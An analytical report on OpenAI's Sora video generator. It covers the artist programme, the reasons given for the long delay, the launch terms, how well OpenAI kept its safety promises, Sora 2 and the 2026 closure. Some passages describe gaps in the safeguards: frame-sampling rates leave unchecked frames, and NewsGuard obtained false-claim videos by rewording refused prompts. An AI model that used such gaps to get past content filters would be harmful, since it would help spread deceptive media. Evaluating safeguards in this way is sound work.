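*Air Head* shows how hard it was to separate feedback from promotion. OpenAI asked the filmmakers shy kids to try Sora and tell its researchers what worked. Walter Woodman, who directed the film, told No Film School that they "just started to make stuff," which eventually became *Air Head*. When the researchers saw it, they were surprised that a character could look so consistent. OpenAI then used the film to show the public what Sora could do.

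The Tribeca films served both purposes too. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, joined the filmmakers for the public premiere and said in the press release from Tribeca (2024) that the company was "eager to learn" from the project. On the day Sora went on sale, OpenAI published another artist's endorsement in *Minne Atairu & Sora* (2024).

OpenAI could still have separated testing from promotion in its terms. It could have paid artists for testing even if they made nothing it wanted to show, and published their criticisms beside their praise. The programme did not silence everyone, since some artists criticised Sora in the press while the public was still waiting for access. Cederberg compared its control over timing to a slot machine, and Trillo told the Los Angeles Times that users had to accept "how chaotic it is". But OpenAI's March showcase contained almost nothing but praise.

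The signatories also wrote that OpenAI had promised they would be "red teamers" as well as early testers and creative partners, and Elwes later described the programme as a "red teaming" initiative. In February, OpenAI had presented red teamers, who test for safety risks, and artists as separate groups with different jobs. OpenAI did not address the claimed promise in its reply to the protest, so this claim too rests on the protesters' word.

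If OpenAI did make the promise, it blurred its own distinction between artists and red teamers when recruiting the artists. Checking outputs before release would make sense for red teamers, whose job is to produce harmful material, but is much harder to justify for artists who want to publish their work. Whatever OpenAI called them, the artists did contribute to safety testing, because OpenAI used their prompts in its evaluations.

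## How long did the restriction last, and what was released?

OpenAI kept Sora from the general public for 298 days and gave more reasons for the wait over time. In February it mainly cited safety. By the end of October its executives had also cited elections, cost, model quality and a shortage of computing power. The version it released made shorter clips than the one it had previewed, and only paying adults outside the EU, the UK and a few neighbouring countries could use it. OpenAI kept most of its February promises, but delivered a different detection tool from the one it had described.

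### The reasons OpenAI gave from March to October

Early on, Tim Brooks of the Sora team told the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee that OpenAI had no "current timelines" for turning Sora into a product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora will not be released "anytime soon"*. The team was still collecting feedback. Early users wanted more control than a text prompt gave them, and the model had trouble with hands and complex movement.

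Sora was also slow. The Decoder reported that when Bloomberg's journalists supplied four prompts for a demonstration, OpenAI ran only two and said its researchers were short of time. In one of the two clips, a parrot turned into a monkey. OpenAI would have had to deal with these ordinary problems of an unfinished product even if nobody had wanted to misuse Sora.

In March, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would come out within the year. Hetzner reported that Murati also said it was still "much, much more expensive" to run than the image generator DALL·E. OpenAI had concentrated on making the model as capable as possible and had only just started to make it cheap and easy to use.

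The Journal asked whether Murati would be comfortable releasing Sora before the US election in November. Murati replied that OpenAI would not release anything it did not "feel confident on when it comes to how it might affect global elections". This answer set no date, and OpenAI could have met the condition before November. The condition also applied to elections outside the US, and India, the EU and the UK were expected to vote that year. Murati did not say what would make the company confident enough.

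OpenAI gave legislators a narrower account. In May it prepared slides on its approach to that year's elections for a California Senate committee. OpenAI (2024) listed its decision not to release Sora publicly under the heading "Safety by design", right after a passage about red teaming new models before launch. It did not mention cost or unfinished engineering. Keeping Sora off the market did protect voters from it, whatever the motive. But OpenAI was presenting the whole delay as a precaution two months after Murati had said the model was too expensive to sell widely.

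The Information, citing a person who had spoken to OpenAI's executives, reported that the company was training a new version of Sora by September. OpenAI hoped it would quickly produce better and longer clips than those shown in February. The autumn round of red teaming, which tested the model's safeguards, started the same month.

The Information also noted that investors had worried in February about Sora's effect on rival video start-ups, and suggested that six months without a launch might have eased those worries. If so, OpenAI was losing some of its lead by waiting, which is a reason to doubt that the delay was only a publicity device.

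When OpenAI's executives answered questions on Reddit on 31 October, one user asked whether Sora was being held up by safety or by the computing power and time needed to run it. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said it was both, and that OpenAI also had to "perfect the model". Weil singled out impersonation among the safety problems, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*. He did not mention elections, although the US was to vote five days later. In the same session, Sam Altman replied to a question about GPT-5 by saying that OpenAI faced "limitations and hard decisions" in dividing its computing resources among its projects.

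OpenAI's executives changed how much they said publicly about the reasons for the restriction, and to whom. The reasons may not have changed much, since Bloomberg had reported soon after the announcement that the model was not technically ready.

### Did the US election decide the date?

The US election was on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, and OpenAI released Sora 34 days later. The release date fits Murati's condition well, but it fits the other explanations about as well.

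Even if the election had played no part, we would expect a launch around December. A new version was reportedly still in training in September, and outside testing continued until December. A release before the 5 November election would have meant cutting the testing short or selling the older, slower model.

If OpenAI had decided in March to wait until after the vote, it would have had little reason to hurry its engineers or testers, and they might have finished in December because nobody needed them to finish sooner. The slow work would then be a result of the election decision, although from outside it would look like an independent cause of the delay. A launch plan from the summer or a record of when OpenAI judged the model ready could settle the matter, but OpenAI has published neither.

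The danger Murati had described also remained after the American campaign ended, because other countries would soon be voting. OpenAI evidently expected the problem to continue, since it launched Sora with a filter for deceptive election content. If it had become confident about global elections by December, it must have been relying on its safeguards as well as on the American election being over.

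When OpenAI released Sora in December, it said it was introducing the technology "now to give society time to explore its possibilities" and develop norms and safeguards. In February, it had instead wanted time to make Sora safer before the release. The December reason is closer to OpenAI's older argument that a company learns about a system from ordinary use. OpenAI did not explain why it had not started giving society that time in February.

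### What subscribers could use on 9 December

OpenAI included Sora Turbo in its two paid ChatGPT plans for individuals, Plus and Pro, and offered it on a separate website, Sora.com. Plus subscribers could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, a low resolution, or fewer at 720p. Pro subscribers got ten times as much usage, higher resolutions and longer clips.

Clips could run for up to 20 seconds, a third of the maximum OpenAI had advertised in February. OpenAI did not explain the limit. Cost is a likely reason, since longer videos take more computing and OpenAI said it was still trying to make the technology "affordable for everyone". Quality is another likely reason, since OpenAI acknowledged that Sora Turbo often produced unrealistic physics and struggled with complex actions over long durations.

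Subscribers also got editing tools, including a storyboard for specifying what should appear at particular moments. People without a subscription could watch other users' videos on the site and read the prompts behind them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora video generation AI model arrives globally later today*.

At launch, OpenAI still excluded anyone under 18 and did not include Sora in its ChatGPT plans for teams, large companies and universities. It also left out the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Altman said on the launch livestream that Sora might take some time to reach Europe and the UK. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Sora: Everything You Need to Know* cited the Guardian's explanation that Sora still had to comply with European data protection and digital services law and with Britain's Online Safety Act. In its launch post,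 OpenAI gave no reason and said only that it was working to expand access in the coming months.

Under the strictest limit, only a small group of early testers could upload photographs or videos of real people for Sora to animate. OpenAI said artists valued this feature, but it wanted to watch how the group used it before offering it more widely. It showed these testers reminders of its rules in the product and banned uploads showing minors.

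Sora's restriction on depicting people applied to uploads, and only invited testers were exempt. Other subscribers could still describe an imaginary person in words, and OpenAI wrote in its system card that its prompt-rewriting software gave people in prompts specific attributes. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) overstated the restriction by reporting that only invited testers could make videos of humans. The distinction matters for misinformation because users can make a video of a fake protest or a fake election worker without uploading anybody's photograph.

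Reuters' *OpenAI releases text-to-video model Sora for ChatGPT Plus and Pro users* (2024) wrongly reported that OpenAI had limited the research preview to safety testers; artists also had access.

Some eligible subscribers could not get in on the first day. The Associated Press reported that so many people tried to join that OpenAI temporarily stopped creating new Sora accounts. The pause fits what Weil had said about computing capacity, but it is weak evidence about the previous ten months, because a company can have enough capacity for normal use and still run short in a launch-day rush.

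OpenAI had said in 2023 that it released its systems to a steadily broadening group of people. Access to Sora widened mostly in one step, from several hundred invited users to every adult Plus and Pro subscriber in most of the countries where ChatGPT was available. OpenAI expanded permission to upload material showing real people more gradually.

### The February promises and what OpenAI delivered

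The table compares the six steps OpenAI announced in February with what it reported at launch.

| Promise in February | What OpenAI reported in December | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing by red teamers | Two rounds of outside testing | Yes |
| Tools to detect misleading content, such as a classifier that recognises Sora's videos | An internal reverse video search tool | Partly |
| C2PA metadata | Metadata on every video | Yes |
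| A text classifier that rejects prohibited prompts | Prompt classifiers and blocklists, with software that rewrites some prompts | Largely |
| Image classifiers that review "the frames of every video" | Checks on finished videos, at one or two frames a second for two kinds of risk | Depends on the reading |
| Engagement with policymakers, educators and artists | An extensive artists' programme, but no account of work with policymakers or educators | Clearly for artists only |

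The detection tool is the hardest to judge. A detection classifier would classify a video from its content alone, whereas a reverse search normally looks for a match in a store of known videos. OpenAI said its search used "technical attributes" of Sora's videos but did not describe the method, so the tool may include some kind of classifier.

A search could be a better tool for OpenAI than a classifier. Every Sora video came from the company's own systems, so it could in principle keep a record of them all. A match with a stored video would be stronger evidence than a classifier's estimate, though heavy editing might prevent a match.

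The main weakness is that OpenAI built the search tool for its own investigators. A journalist with a suspicious clip could look for C2PA metadata but could not run the search. OpenAI had been more open with its image generator, telling the California committee in May that it had begun giving researchers early access to a tool for recognising DALL·E 3 images. Aditya Ramesh of the Sora team had also told Brownlee that OpenAI planned to adapt the DALL·E 3 classifier for Sora. At launch, the company said only that it was interested in partnerships with outside organisations to test the search tool. It had never promised outsiders access, but the people who most often have to check videos in public got little help.

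In February, OpenAI wrote that it used image classifiers "to review the frames of every video generated", which could mean every frame or only some frames from each video. In December, it reported scanning two frames per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. It gave no rate for nudity or violence.

A 20-second clip at 30 frames per second, a common rate, has 600 frames. OpenAI would check about 40 of them for child safety and 20 for election deception. Anything on screen for a full second would appear in at least one checked frame. An image shown for a quarter of a second would have about a one in two chance of appearing in a frame checked for child safety, and about a one in four chance for election deception.

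Checking only a sample of frames is sensible, because neighbouring frames are usually almost identical and most deceptive videos need to show something for longer than the interval between samples. It does leave a small gap, because someone who wants a single still image could pause the video at an unchecked frame.

In February, OpenAI had planned to reject certain prompts. By December, it was also using software to rewrite some of them by removing public figures' names, describing branded objects in generic terms and rewording requests for the style of a living artist. Someone who asked for a famous actor might therefore get a video of a stranger instead of a refusal. If the rewriting works, it protects the actor as well as a refusal would, but OpenAI published no figures on how often it worked.

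There is little public record of OpenAI's outreach to policymakers. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, repeated the planned safety steps at the Munich Security Conference the day after the announcement, according to Value the Markets' *Sora is ChatGPT maker OpenAI's new text-to-video generator*. The California slides contained one sentence on Sora. OpenAI had promised to "understand their concerns", but in both cases it was telling policymakers about its own precautions. It may well have done more in private meetings, but its system card covers the lessons from artists in some detail and contains nothing comparable from policymakers or educators.

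### Sora 2 and the closure

OpenAI released its next video model, Sora 2, without a similar wait. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company gave the app to all its staff a week before announcing the model, then opened it to invited members of the public in the US and Canada on the day of the announcement, 30 September 2025. That October, NewsGuard tested Sora 2 with 20 false claims and obtained videos for 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt and five after analysts reworded a refused prompt once or twice. These results do not measure the safeguards of 2024, because Sora 2 was a different model with its own filters, including checks on transcripts of the generated speech. Most of NewsGuard's videos were also imitation news broadcasts in which an anchor spoke the false claim, and the 2024 version could not generate speech. A fair comparison would have required running the same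 claims through Sora Turbo, which was still available.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a significant amount of computing capacity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It shut the website and app on 26 April, 503 days after the December 2024 launch, and scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was discussing reviving Sora with a new start-up that makes AI video technology for filmmakers. Bill Peebles, who had led the Sora project, founded the company with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former Dropbox chief financial officer. OpenAI would receive shares in return, but the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, according to 智东西's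 *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of that report.
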